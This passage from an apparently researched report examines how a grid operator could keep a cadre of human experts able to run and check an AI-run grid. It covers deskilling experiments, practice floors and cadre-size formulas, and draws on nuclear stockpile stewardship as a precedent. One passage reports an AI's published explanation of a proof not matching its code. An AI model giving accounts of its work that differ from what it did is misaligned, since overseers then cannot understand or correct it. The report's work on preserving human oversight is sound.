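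Other experiments point the other way. Fan describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) of 211 people with or without an AI assistant. Those given the assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when working without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) that found no later loss of skill. It also cites Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who estimated from 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students that AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores. That study was not randomised, so students who took up AI may have differed in other ways.

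The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports this with a logic-puzzle experiment in which later skill depended more on how much people reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. Fan is more cautious, noting that the explanation remains unproven because experimenters have randomised which tool people get but not how much of the thinking they do. The experiments are also short. Barcaui (2025) had one of the longest delays before testing, 45 days, and people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one. By contrast, the operator expects training a crew of dispatchers to take two years.

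A cadre's recruits should therefore probably write their own plans before they see the AI's. An AI can still be useful as an examiner. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measured dimensions. But more effort is not always better. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) found that students who received only prompts to reflect revised their work less often than students who were told what to fix, because novices often could not act on the prompts.

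Recruits also need time with experts. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that AI speeds up senior engineers but can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with experts. An operator that counts only its experts' own practice hours could maintain all its current skills but lose them when those experts retire.

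### Practice floors in aviation and nuclear power

Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Each year, every licensee must also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, in a simulator if necessary.

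The reactor rule's minimum comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter. A full-time shift worker at the electricity operator would work about 34 hours a week, or about 440 a quarter, so the minimum is roughly 13% of a full-time job. The rule is probably the best precedent for a cadre because it combines regular work, a test and a way to return after an absence. But it counts shifts, and in a control room where AI made the decisions, someone might spend a shift approving them. The electricity operator's own rule would have to count only hours worked without the AI.

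The aviation rule has a similar gap. An American airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, but the rule does not cover the hours between takeoff and landing, when the autopilot may be flying. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to build manual flying into their operations and training. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at flying by hand, and was not well placed to determine how often they did it.

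Gan and Gan would instead have the operator decide which errors its experts must be able to catch unaided, and for how long before help arrives, then test whether they can. The test results would determine the hours of practice. In Park and colleagues' model, simulated people needed to keep 40% of tasks to stay above the threshold for resilience. That is far more than the reactor rule's 13%, but neither figure comes from measuring how skilled people forget.

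### Why a better AI can require more practice

Suppose people learn only from cases that the AI gets wrong, and lose a little skill with every case they leave to it. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, following Singh and colleagues (2026), works out how many cases people would then have to work themselves. Let $h$ be the share they work and $\pi$ the share of cases in which the AI fails. Let $\varphi$ be the rate at which people learn from failures and $\gamma$ the rate at which skill erodes. Skill stays constant when learning balances erosion:

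$$\varphi \pi h = \gamma (1-h)$$

Solving for $h$ gives the smallest share that keeps skill constant:

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi \pi + \gamma}$$

If $\varphi = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, people learn as much from one failure as they forget over 20 delegated cases. When the AI fails in 10% of cases, people must work ten cases to meet one failure. They can therefore delegate 20 cases for every 10 they work, which means working 33% of all cases. When the AI fails in only 1% of cases, they must work 100 cases for every 20 they delegate, or 83% of all cases. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox, because a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from and so requires them to do more of the work to stay competent.

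Bauer's own estimates are 75% for software development and 92% for radiology, where he assumes the AI fails in only 10% of cases. He presents his parameters as orders of magnitude, and he based radiology's erosion rate partly on the disputed Polish study, which he notes has since received a correction. Halving that rate still gives an estimate of 85% for radiology.

Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for human skill only when it reduces errors enough to justify the cost. In their numerical example, the organisation with the best automated checker stops all routine practice. It catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, against 86.8% at the organisation with the worst checker. When the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% at the other organisation. The gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods because retraining starts immediately. These percentages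 depend on parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, but together with Bauer's formula they suggest that a firm would pay for less practice just as its staff needed more.

### Planted failures and simulators

Having dispatchers do 83% of the work by hand would defeat the purpose of an AI-run grid. The operator could instead slip faulty plans into the cases its experts work, so that they have failures to learn from, and use software to stop those plans from reaching the grid. If one in five of those cases were faulty, an expert could expect to meet a failure by working 5 cases out of 25, or 20%, however good the AI became.

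In a simulator, every exercise can be a failure. If a simulated failure teaches as much as a real one, one exercise makes up for 20 delegated cases, and the share falls to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If it teaches half as much, the experts need two exercises for every 20 delegated cases, or 9.1%. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training, but they add that someone must check, task by task, whether exercises cover the same range of cases as routine work. Experts who know that one plan in five has a planted fault may also read plans more suspiciously than they would on an ordinary day.

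### Do only failures teach?

The paradox depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from a case the AI would have handled correctly. Taken literally, this implies that if the AI never failed, people would have to do all the work to keep their skill and would learn nothing from it, which is hard to believe. A dispatcher who writes tomorrow's plan herself and then sees how the day goes is practising, whether or not the AI would have written a good plan. Recent practice also predicted how well the 126 pilots flew, and most of their recent flights were presumably uneventful.

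Bauer tests a weaker assumption by letting people learn something from checking a correct case. Let $\kappa$ be what a correct case teaches as a fraction of what a failure teaches. The formula becomes

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\,(\kappa + \pi(1-\kappa)) + \gamma}$$

The table applies it with the same values as before, $\varphi = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$.

| What people learn from | Share at 10% AI failures | Share at 1% AI failures |
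|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's failures ($\kappa = 0$) | 33% | 83% |
| Correct cases a tenth as much ($\kappa = 0.1$) | 21% | 31% |
| Correct cases half as much ($\kappa = 0.5$) | 8% | 9% |

Bauer points out that the required share still rises with reliability for every $\kappa$ below 1, but at $\kappa = 0.5$ it rises by less than one percentage point, which no operator would notice. He argues that $\kappa$ is probably close to zero, citing an experiment in which inexperienced readers of mammograms rated 79.7% correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. This shows that people defer to an AI while they check it, but not how much they learn from checking. Experts who write plans with the AI off have nothing to defer to, so their $\kappa$ could be much higher.

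On the same assumptions, a minimum of 13% of the work, like the reactor rule's, would keep skill constant if experts learned about a third as much from an average hour of unaided work as from a failure. Nobody knows whether they do. Bauer considers $\kappa$ the most valuable parameter to estimate directly, and grid operators could try to do so with a six-month trial. Half of the experts would write plans by hand for 13% of their time, while the other half spent the same amount of time checking the AI's plans. An examiner would test everyone without the AI before and after. One operator with four to six experts could not learn much from this trial, but twenty operators sharing results might.

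## How would a standing cadre be organized, and how many experts would it need?

Even if such a trial settled how many hours each expert should practise, the operator would still have to decide how many experts to keep, who should employ them, and what they should do while the AI runs the grid.

### What people have proposed

The best-known proposal is the Strategic Human Capacity Reserve, from *Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. It responds to two trends that compound each other, deskilling and supersession (AI developing capabilities beyond current human expertise). The aim is strategic resilience, which the paper defines as a society's ability to maintain power over critical systems relative to advanced AI. The paper proposes the reserve as a research direction and calls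 for study of threat modelling, skill measurement and policy development.

The electricity operator would use threat modelling to decide which interruptions to prepare for, since a weekend outage and a permanent loss of trust in the AI call for very different cadres. It would measure skill by testing whether the experts can still spot a bad plan unaided. Policy development would cover who pays the experts and who can order them into the control room.

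*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that governments should fund "flight simulators for work", in which experts keep their skills by practising on simulated emergencies. Governments already subsidise training in aviation, medicine and defence, and the paper proposes extending this to cybersecurity, emergency response, infrastructure operations and financial policy. It warns that a generation without independent judgement would leave AI to check AI, and that the checkers would share the same errors.

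Jordan (2026), in *Human Agency in the Age of AI*, sorts domains by how bad a failure would be. Where a failure could be catastrophic, irreversible, time-critical or constitutionally significant, he would require a parallel human-run system and routine drills with the AI off. His examples of such domains include nuclear command and the management of systemic financial risk. He doesn't list power grids, but they would seem to qualify, given the risk of a regional blackout in midwinter. He would also require some professionals, including doctors, to prove periodically that they are competent without AI.

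Rohde suggests that public bodies could favour suppliers that keep training apprentices. This would cost the purchaser little directly, but a supplier could run a large apprenticeship scheme that never teaches anyone to work without the AI.

### Five ways to employ the experts

The operator could organise its cadre in at least five ways.

| Design | Who trains the experts | What they do all day | How they stay current |
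|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time stewards | Former dispatchers, later the senior stewards | Simulator exercises, experiments on the AI, teaching | They examine each new version of the AI |
| Working staff on rotation | Qualified colleagues, at the desk | Their usual engineering jobs, plus regular shifts without the AI | Their usual jobs show them how the grid is changing |
| Part-time reserve | The operator, in a long course and then regular drills | A job somewhere else | Briefings and simulator sessions at each drill |
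| University posts | Universities, with placements at the operator | Research and teaching | Access to the escrow deposit and joint projects with the operator |
| Parallel team | Serving members of the team | Write a full schedule from live data before seeing the AI's | They meet every new condition on the day it arises |

Full-time stewards would probably understand the AI best, because they could spend weeks on one puzzling decision. Their weakness is that nothing they do affects the grid, so they would know how the AI weighs fuel prices against line limits but not practical details such as which station's engineer is always late.

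Rotation fixes this and leaves most of the work to the AI. If 30 dispatchers each worked seven 8-hour shifts a quarter, the minimum for American reactor operators, they would work 1,680 hours in total. Keeping one control-room seat filled around the clock takes 2,184 hours a quarter, so people would hold one of the six seats about three-quarters of the time and the AI would do everything else. But rotation depends on the staff having engineering jobs to rotate from. If the AI takes over those jobs too, rotation becomes full-time stewardship.

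A part-time reserve on the military model could also get enough hours. American reservists typically train one weekend a month and two weeks a year, or about 38 days. At eight hours a day, that is roughly 300 hours, more than the reactor minimum of 224 to 240. But if the supplier retrains the AI every month, reservists would start each monthly drill with a version they had never seen. Retired dispatchers could fill such a reserve at first, but their successors would need years of full-time training before a weekend a month could keep them competent.

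Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, argues that universities should see themselves as stewards of human expertise. They have experts spread over many institutions, some protection from commercial pressure, and a habit of keeping unfashionable subjects alive, and they train new experts through teaching. He thinks it would be reckless to dismantle this system on the assumption that rebuilding it would be easy. His subject is mathematics, though, where a good library holds most of what a researcher needs. A professor of power engineering knows how grids behave in general but may never have seen a particular operator's network, so university posts suit teaching better than emergency response. Koberda also warns that a polished dissertation no longer proves its author's competence, because AI could have done much of the work. Operators should therefore test graduates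 without AI before counting them as part of the cadre.

A parallel team is the design closest to what Jordan asks for in his top tier. It could take over within minutes, and its daily disagreements with the AI would be a valuable record. But it needs the full crew of 40, and its schedules go unused. The team also gets poor feedback, because the grid follows the AI's schedule and only a simulator can show how the team's own would have turned out. A cheaper version would write parallel schedules for one shift in three, or only in winter, when mistakes matter most.

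### Why 40 experts are not enough

In their hypothesis, Trifonov and Levit treat expertise as a stock that grows with practice and shrinks with disuse and departures. An operator planning a cadre needs to track these gains and losses, and Gan and Gan give a formula for doing so.

Suppose an interruption begins today and the operator at once starts training replacements. They will not be ready for some time, and meanwhile the existing experts keep leaving. To have enough capability throughout, the operator must start with more than it needs:

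$$K \ge \frac{K^*}{q^{\,L-1}}$$

$K$ is the stock on the day the interruption begins, $K^*$ is the stock required, $q$ is the share of the stock that survives each period, and $L$ is the number of periods before new training counts. The exponent is $L-1$ because the first period's decisions are made before any stock is lost.

In Gan and Gan's example, the required stock of capability is 1, 90% of capability survives each period, and training takes four periods. A stock of 1 falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before new trainees add to it. A stock of $1/0.9^3 = 1.372$ falls to 1 over the same time, so the organization needs to start with 37% more than the requirement.

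For the electricity operator, suppose that 8% of the experts leave each year and that training takes five years. The 24 months assumed earlier would produce a crew that can keep a grid running, whereas five years allows for people who can also explain the AI's behaviour and teach. The operator then needs

$$\frac{40}{0.92^4} = 55.8,$$

or 56 experts. With no recruits arriving, their number would fall to about 52, 47, 44 and finally 40. In ordinary years the operator would have to replace 8% of 56, which is four or five people a year. At five years' training each, about 22 recruits would be in training at any time, so the payroll would be nearer 78 than 56.

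The answer is sensitive to both assumptions. The table gives the experts needed to keep 40 in post.

| Yearly departures | 2 years' training | 5 years' training | 8 years' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 42 | 48 | 54 |
| 8% | 44 | 56 | 72 |
| 15% | 48 | 77 | 125 |

Departures might well rise during an interruption, because 40 people would be running a grid by hand with little room for leave. If the departure rate rose from 8% to 15%, a cadre of 56 would be 21 people short. Shortening the training helps most when departures are high, which is another reason to invest in good simulators and teachers.

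### What the figure of 56 leaves out

The formula gives the average outcome. If each expert independently has an 8% chance of leaving in any year, a cadre of 56 has roughly a two-in-five chance of falling below 40 by the fifth year. To be 95% sure of keeping 40, the operator would need to start with 64. Small groups are more vulnerable to chance departures. If the operator kept only a teaching core of six experts and needed at least four, the chance of falling below four over the same period would be 23%.

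The formula also uses a once-a-year headcount. If people leave steadily throughout the year, the crew would fall below 40 in the months before the first new trainees qualify, and preventing that would take 61 people.

The operator needs fewer experts if recruits are already in training. Gan and Gan's full condition subtracts any training due to finish during the interruption. If enough recruits kept qualifying to replace everyone who left, 40 experts would be enough, so the other 16 are insurance against having no recruits or having their training stop. Training could easily stop, because the people who teach the recruits would also be running the grid. If only the recruits within two years of finishing qualified, at four a year, the operator would need 47 experts. A short interruption also requires fewer people, little more than 40 if the AI were back within a year.

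Not all 16 have to be full-time employees. The operator needs 40 people on the first day and the rest only as colleagues leave, so retired dispatchers and reservists could fill many of the remaining places and would have time for a refresher course first.

The two jobs need separate counts. Keeping 30 dispatchers takes 42 people, and keeping ten outage planners takes 14. A single total can hide a shortage in one role, as Gan and Gan show with the machine-learning conference ICLR. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by 59.8% and its list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers get in, grew by only 31.9%. As a result, submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

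Gan and Gan's $K$ actually measures skill, and counting heads is a shortcut that works only if every expert is fully competent. They suggest measuring skill by giving people a mixture of sound and faulty cases and recording how often they raise an alarm about each. The score is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Dispatchers who catch half the faulty plans while rejecting 5% of the sound ones score 1.645. To catch 90% they would have to score 2.93. In Gan and Gan's units, which square the score and subtract what people without the specialist training can do, that takes about 3.4 times as much capability.

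Dispatchers need less skill if they may reject more sound plans. If they may reject 20% of sound plans instead of 5%, the capability they need to catch 90% of faults falls by almost half, from 8.31 to 4.26. During an interruption, the operator could accept the extra rejections and pay for the additional fuel. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound plans can distinguish a weak cadre from a strong one but is too imprecise to detect one year's decline, so the operator would have to pool results over several years or companies.

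### Can a group be too small to keep a skill?

A cadre could keep its numbers and still lose skill if each generation learned a little less than the last. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) modelled how this might happen to a whole society, using the case of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. At the time of European contact, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had a simpler toolkit than people on the mainland, and archaeologists have found that their ancestors once made bone tools and ate fish but later stopped.

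In Henrich's model, each of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. A typical learner falls short by an amount $\alpha$. The results vary, with a spread of $\beta$, and occasionally somebody surpasses the teacher and becomes the next one to copy. The average skill $\bar z$ changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

A large group has more chances of producing an exceptional learner, so it can keep or improve a skill that a small group would lose. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest group that can hold a skill steady:

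$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

If the typical shortfall is three times the spread, the group needs 12 people. At four times it needs 31, and at five times 84. A cadre of 56 could maintain skills with a ratio of up to about 4.6, and a cadre of six only up to 2.4. Because this limit grows with the logarithm of the cadre's size, doubling the cadre raises it by only 0.7. A teacher who spends twice as long with each recruit, and so reduces $\alpha$, might easily achieve more.

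The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed the example, arguing that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived, so a loss of skill isn't needed to explain them. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that the model's result depends on doubtful assumptions, such as learners picking out and copying the single best person, and that the evidence from real societies is weak. Henrich and others have defended the link between population size and cultural complexity, and it has some experimental support. In a computer game that Maxime Derex and colleagues reported in 2013, larger groups were better at preserving a complicated task.

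A cadre should have several advantages over Henrich's society. Recruits can read records, repeat an exercise a hundred times in a simulator, and learn from several experts. The operator can also refuse to qualify anyone who falls short of the standard, so that poorly trained recruits never become teachers. His critical numbers are therefore probably too high for a cadre, though nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for grid dispatch. The point about variation still seems right, because an operator that hires a few more recruits than it has vacancies can choose its next teachers instead of accepting whoever it gets.

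### What can a cadre know when the AI knows more?

The discussion so far assumes that the cadre's knowledge is worth preserving. Under supersession, a cadre could keep its old skills perfectly and still be unable to explain how the grid works.

Chess provides some evidence that experts can learn from an AI system stronger than they are. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal activity for concepts that people might learn. They looked for patterns that distinguished its chosen lines of play from inferior ones, and kept those that appeared more clearly in its own games than in human games. They then kept only the concepts that improved a weaker version of the program when it was trained on example positions.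 They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the remaining concepts and showed them AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind.

Four players are too few to tell how much of the gain came from the new concepts rather than practice. But the operator's stewards could adapt the method by looking for patterns in the AI's unusual decisions, testing each one on a simpler dispatch model, and turning those that pass into simulator exercises. Chess is a favourable case because its rules never change and the grandmasters were already among the best players alive. Even after learning a few of AlphaZero's ideas, they were still much weaker than AlphaZero.

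Mathematicians faced a harder version of the problem in autumn 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University.

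In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs. Alpöge chose the approach, but he said Claude then "far outpaced me" and warned that his own summary of its part "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. Being a specialist and working on the proof from the start did not guarantee that he could keep up.

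Checking an AI's work is useful even without understanding it. A dispatcher who could never have found the AI's schedule can run it through an ordinary grid simulator to see whether any line overloads. But the simulator confirms only that the schedule respects the limits someone entered, so a cadre has to know whether those limits are correct. Similarly, the proof checker Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a given statement, and a person has to make sure it is the right statement.

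The AI's explanation can also differ from what it did. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A control-room crew that relied on a similarly mismatched explanation would misunderstand what the AI had done.

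Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes mathematicians as divided over what a proof is worth if a computer has checked it but no person has read it in full. Some think little has changed except that understanding now comes after proof instead of before it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites the mathematician Scott Armstrong's view that this would take people some weeks for the Navier–Stokes proof. At the end of October, people were still trying to follow it. M. Levent Doğan of Munich asks why anyone should assume that an AI good enough to prove theorems will stay unable to explain them. If he is right, supersession is a temporary problem, and a cadre could learn new methods as fast as the AI could teach them.

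In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) expects AI to become better at explaining but doubts that this will be enough. Readers can see where the difficulty lies from an author's apologetic remark or unusually careful step, and Tao thinks much of a field's tacit knowledge is passed on this way. An AI can remove those signs, leaving a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. After someone has written up a proof clearly, other mathematicians still have to digest it, accept it, and work it into the textbooks. He calls that last stage the slowest and most valuable, and the one AI can speed up least. If proofs arrive faster than people can absorb them, the backlog grows at every stage.

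A backlog is already forming, as the AI used in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) has produced more solutions than the paper's authors can digest. The paper proposes sharing them with groups of researchers, who would each announce which result they are working on, establish what is new in it, and publish an account under their own names. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) says it is unclear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

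The operator's cadre could copy the digestion groups. Two or three experts would take an unfamiliar method the AI uses, work out why it succeeds, and teach it to the others. The cadre would need to keep pace with the AI. If the AI adopted five new methods a month and the cadre could digest only three, after two years the grid would depend on 48 methods that nobody could explain.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* proposes that mathematicians wait for the explanation before they accept a result. Waiting does fairly little harm in mathematics, where a theorem can sit unaccepted for a year. The grid operator could likewise bar the AI from using a new method until the cadre understood it, but customers would lose the savings in the meantime. A middle course is to allow methods the cadre doesn't yet understand only where the grid could return safely to methods it does understand. In the earlier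 example, the old methods could deliver 8,000 megawatts, so the operator might let the AI use any method on mild days but require methods the cadre understood for anything that raised peak demand beyond what people could supply.

An expert who has fallen behind the AI should not count towards the 56. If a quarter of the cadre had not kept up with the last few years' changes, the operator would effectively have 42 experts. That is enough to start running the grid, but if no recruits qualified, the number would fall below 40 within a year.

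## Which reserves of expertise have lasted for decades or centuries?

Nobody seems to have kept a standing cadre for a sector run by AI, so evidence on whether one could last has to come from other fields. In a few fields, people have maintained an expertise for decades after losing the ordinary work that sustained it. The largest effort is in the United States, where scientists have had to vouch for nuclear warheads without test explosions since 1992.

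### Vouching for warheads without tests

The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The last, code-named Divider, took place in September 1992 (Arms Control Association, *A Former Nuclear Test Site’s New Role*). In 1993 the government began stockpile stewardship, a programme meant to maintain confidence in the warheads without further tests.

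The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) calls nuclear tests the ultimate validation of the design procedures, the computer codes and the designers' judgement. But the tests never settled everything. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (the Chiles Commission, 1999) noted that the country very rarely tested a complete weapon from launch to detonation. It did so only once with a ballistic missile, in May 1962. Experts had always combined partial evidence into a judgement, and after 1992 they had to do so without new nuclear tests, the most decisive part of that evidence.

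The commission thought two other changes were important. The country had stopped producing new warheads continuously, so it could no longer replace a defective model quickly and had to predict faults instead. The existing warheads were also aging beyond anyone's experience, and the plan was to replace their components rather than whole warheads.

GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) describes many of the methods that now stand in for a test. They fit together roughly as follows when a component has aged:

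1. Technicians take apart a small sample of warheads and look for cracks, corrosion and chemical changes. The weapons laboratories call this surveillance.
2. Physicists put the changes into a computer model of the explosion and calculate their effect. They check the model against data from the old tests.
3. Experimenters check single stages of the process. In a hydrodynamic experiment, they shock a harmless substitute for plutonium until it flows like a liquid. In a subcritical experiment they compress real plutonium with explosives, but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Large lasers briefly reproduce the temperatures and pressures of a working weapon.
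4. Scientists at the laboratory that did not design the warhead look for mistakes in the analysis.
5. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, report their assessment to the president and Congress each year.

The laboratories combine all this by comparing the margin $M$, the amount by which they expect a warhead to exceed the minimum it needs, with $U$, their uncertainty about that amount. They want $M/U$ to stay well above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some stage needs an output of 100 and the model predicts 130, give or take 10. The ratio is 3. If ageing lowers the prediction to 120 and raises the uncertainty to 20, the ratio falls to 1 and somebody has to act. $U$ includes only the uncertainties that people have thought of, so it would not have included the impurity that made Fogbank work.

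Stewardship has sometimes taught experts things the original designers didn't know. Designers in the 1980s had little idea how long plutonium cores would last. Scientists at the two design laboratories made plutonium samples age faster by mixing in an isotope that decays more quickly, and in 2006 they concluded that most cores would last at least a hundred years. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed the work and broadly agreed. But in 2019 it urged the government to restart core production soon because of the remaining doubts.

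Models have also been badly wrong. Scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California expected that by 2012 its laser would make a fuel capsule release more fusion energy than the laser put in, but they did not succeed until December 2022. A fuel capsule is not a warhead, and the weapons models draw on data from a thousand real explosions. But ignition is one of the few stewardship-era predictions about the physics of an explosion that people could check against the result. No warhead that the laboratories have assessed since 1992 has faced an equivalent test, so their yearly assessments are clearer evidence that the experts agree with one another than that they are right.

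### What the Chiles Commission found

Congress set up the Chiles Commission because it worried that the weapons programme might lose its experts. The commissioners held focus groups with over 1,000 staff and received 5,733 completed questionnaires out of 10,700. They reported in March 1999 that the programme was not in crisis but needed help soon.

The age of the weapons workforce was the most serious problem. More than 34% of its members were over 50, compared with slightly more than 20% of American scientists and engineers generally. Among nuclear designers at the two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, more than 60% were between 50 and 65. A new designer needed at least five years of work alongside experienced ones to become fully capable, so there was limited time to train successors.

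The age structure resulted from ordinary management. After the Cold War, the sites cut staff by hiring fewer people and offering early retirement. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for its weapons divisions while more than 400 left, so it replaced fewer than three in ten. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which makes uranium parts, replaced one in twenty. Each year's cuts were reasonable, but together they nearly eliminated a generation of staff.

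The commission was also concerned about training. It found that without nuclear tests, weapons designers had lost the one event that used to prove a newcomer had learned the job. Technicians might rarely use some repair techniques, because components wear out at different rates. Los Alamos had begun a course for new designers in 1996, and Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, had begun a two-year programme for 12 new employees in 1998. Nobody had yet critically assessed what either taught, or decided how to measure success. The electricity operator could test its recruits with planted faults, but the weapons laboratories have no equivalent at full scale.

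The commission also found that the Energy Department had no plan for recalling experts who had left the programme, even those who had only moved to another job at the same site. It recommended a small Nuclear Weapons Workers Reserve, modelled on the military reserves, and wanted retirees to teach and to review the laboratories' work.

Two years later, the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) still reported "deep morale and personnel problems". A later task force, also led by Chiles, faulted every institution involved in nuclear weapons, including Congress and the Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and again urged measures to keep the remaining talent. These panels have helped the reserve last, though their repeated warnings might mean that nothing improved. They regularly count the experts and report their ages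 to the people who control the money, and most reserves have no outside body that does this.

### Giving designers something to design

By 2015 the laboratories were good at examining old warheads but had little practice creating new ones. National Academies testimony to Congress described the laboratories' reviews of each other's work as healthy and robust, but not their design competition. During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore had competed to design each new warhead. Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* reports that they had held no full-scale competition since 1992 and so had not engineered or built components and systems, which kept designers from using all their skills. A few paper studies had helped only partly.

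The Academies recommended competitions that would end in prototypes, none of which would enter the stockpile. Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in the defence bill for fiscal 2016. The U.S. Code requires the programme to exercise every capability needed across a weapon's life, from design to manufacture, and to pass on "knowledge, skills, and direct experience" from one generation of designers to the next. Congress has since changed how often the laboratories must demonstrate these abilities, from periodically in the U.S. Code (2019) to continually in the current text.

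This is a clear precedent for paying experts to practise a whole task rather than check someone else's work. Approving the AI's plans differs from dispatching in roughly the way that inspecting old warheads differs from designing new ones. The precedent also has a drawback, which Physics Today mentioned at the time: practice designs might lead to real weapons, and they may have done so. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reports that NNSA, the agency that maintains US warheads, is merging two older efforts into a programme for designing and prototyping advanced systems. It has requested $499 million for the programme in fiscal 2027, compared with $305 million for its predecessors, and budget documents hint at three novel weapons.

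NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), testified in April 2026 that the agency would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on production. He cited the B61-13 bomb, whose first unit was completed in May 2025, almost a year early. This is some evidence that the workforce can still produce weapons, though the B61-13 is a variant of an existing bomb.

### The ability to test again

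The United States has maintained its readiness to resume nuclear testing less well than its understanding of its warheads. President Clinton's 1993 directive required the country to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision. From October 2006, *50 USC 2528a* required readiness within 18 months. Yet the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011) still cited 24 to 36 months as the department's obligation. By 2022, officials expected to be able to test within 36 months, using an existing warhead and only limited instruments, and assuming that legal obstacles could be overcome.

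NNSA has not budgeted separately for nuclear test readiness since fiscal 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. It relies instead on people practising related skills in other programmes, mainly in subcritical experiments, of which the United States had conducted 34 by August 2025. These experiments maintain many, but not all, of the skills a test would need. The Chiles Commission had already listed the engineer who supervises lowering a nuclear device into its shaft among the experts who take years to train. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (2020), an article in a US Air Force journal, found daunting organisational hurdles to resuming tests. Its dedication thanks retired testers who kept passing on what they knew.

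Expertise may not be the main limit on how soon a nuclear test could happen. A 2012 National Academies study concluded that environmental and safety rules would delay a test more than technical work or restoring equipment, although a president could waive many of those rules. Nobody can check the 36-month figure by rehearsal. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expect other countries to follow any American test with their own and so catch up in nuclear knowledge.

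In October 2025 President Trump ordered testing to resume, but the government has not said clearly whether it means nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The budget request for fiscal 2027 has no line for nuclear tests, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect other countries' small nuclear tests. The crew dug a large chamber about 300 metres down, lowered in the explosives and recorded the blast. That work must have exercised some of the skills a nuclear test would need.

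### Money and staff in 2025–26

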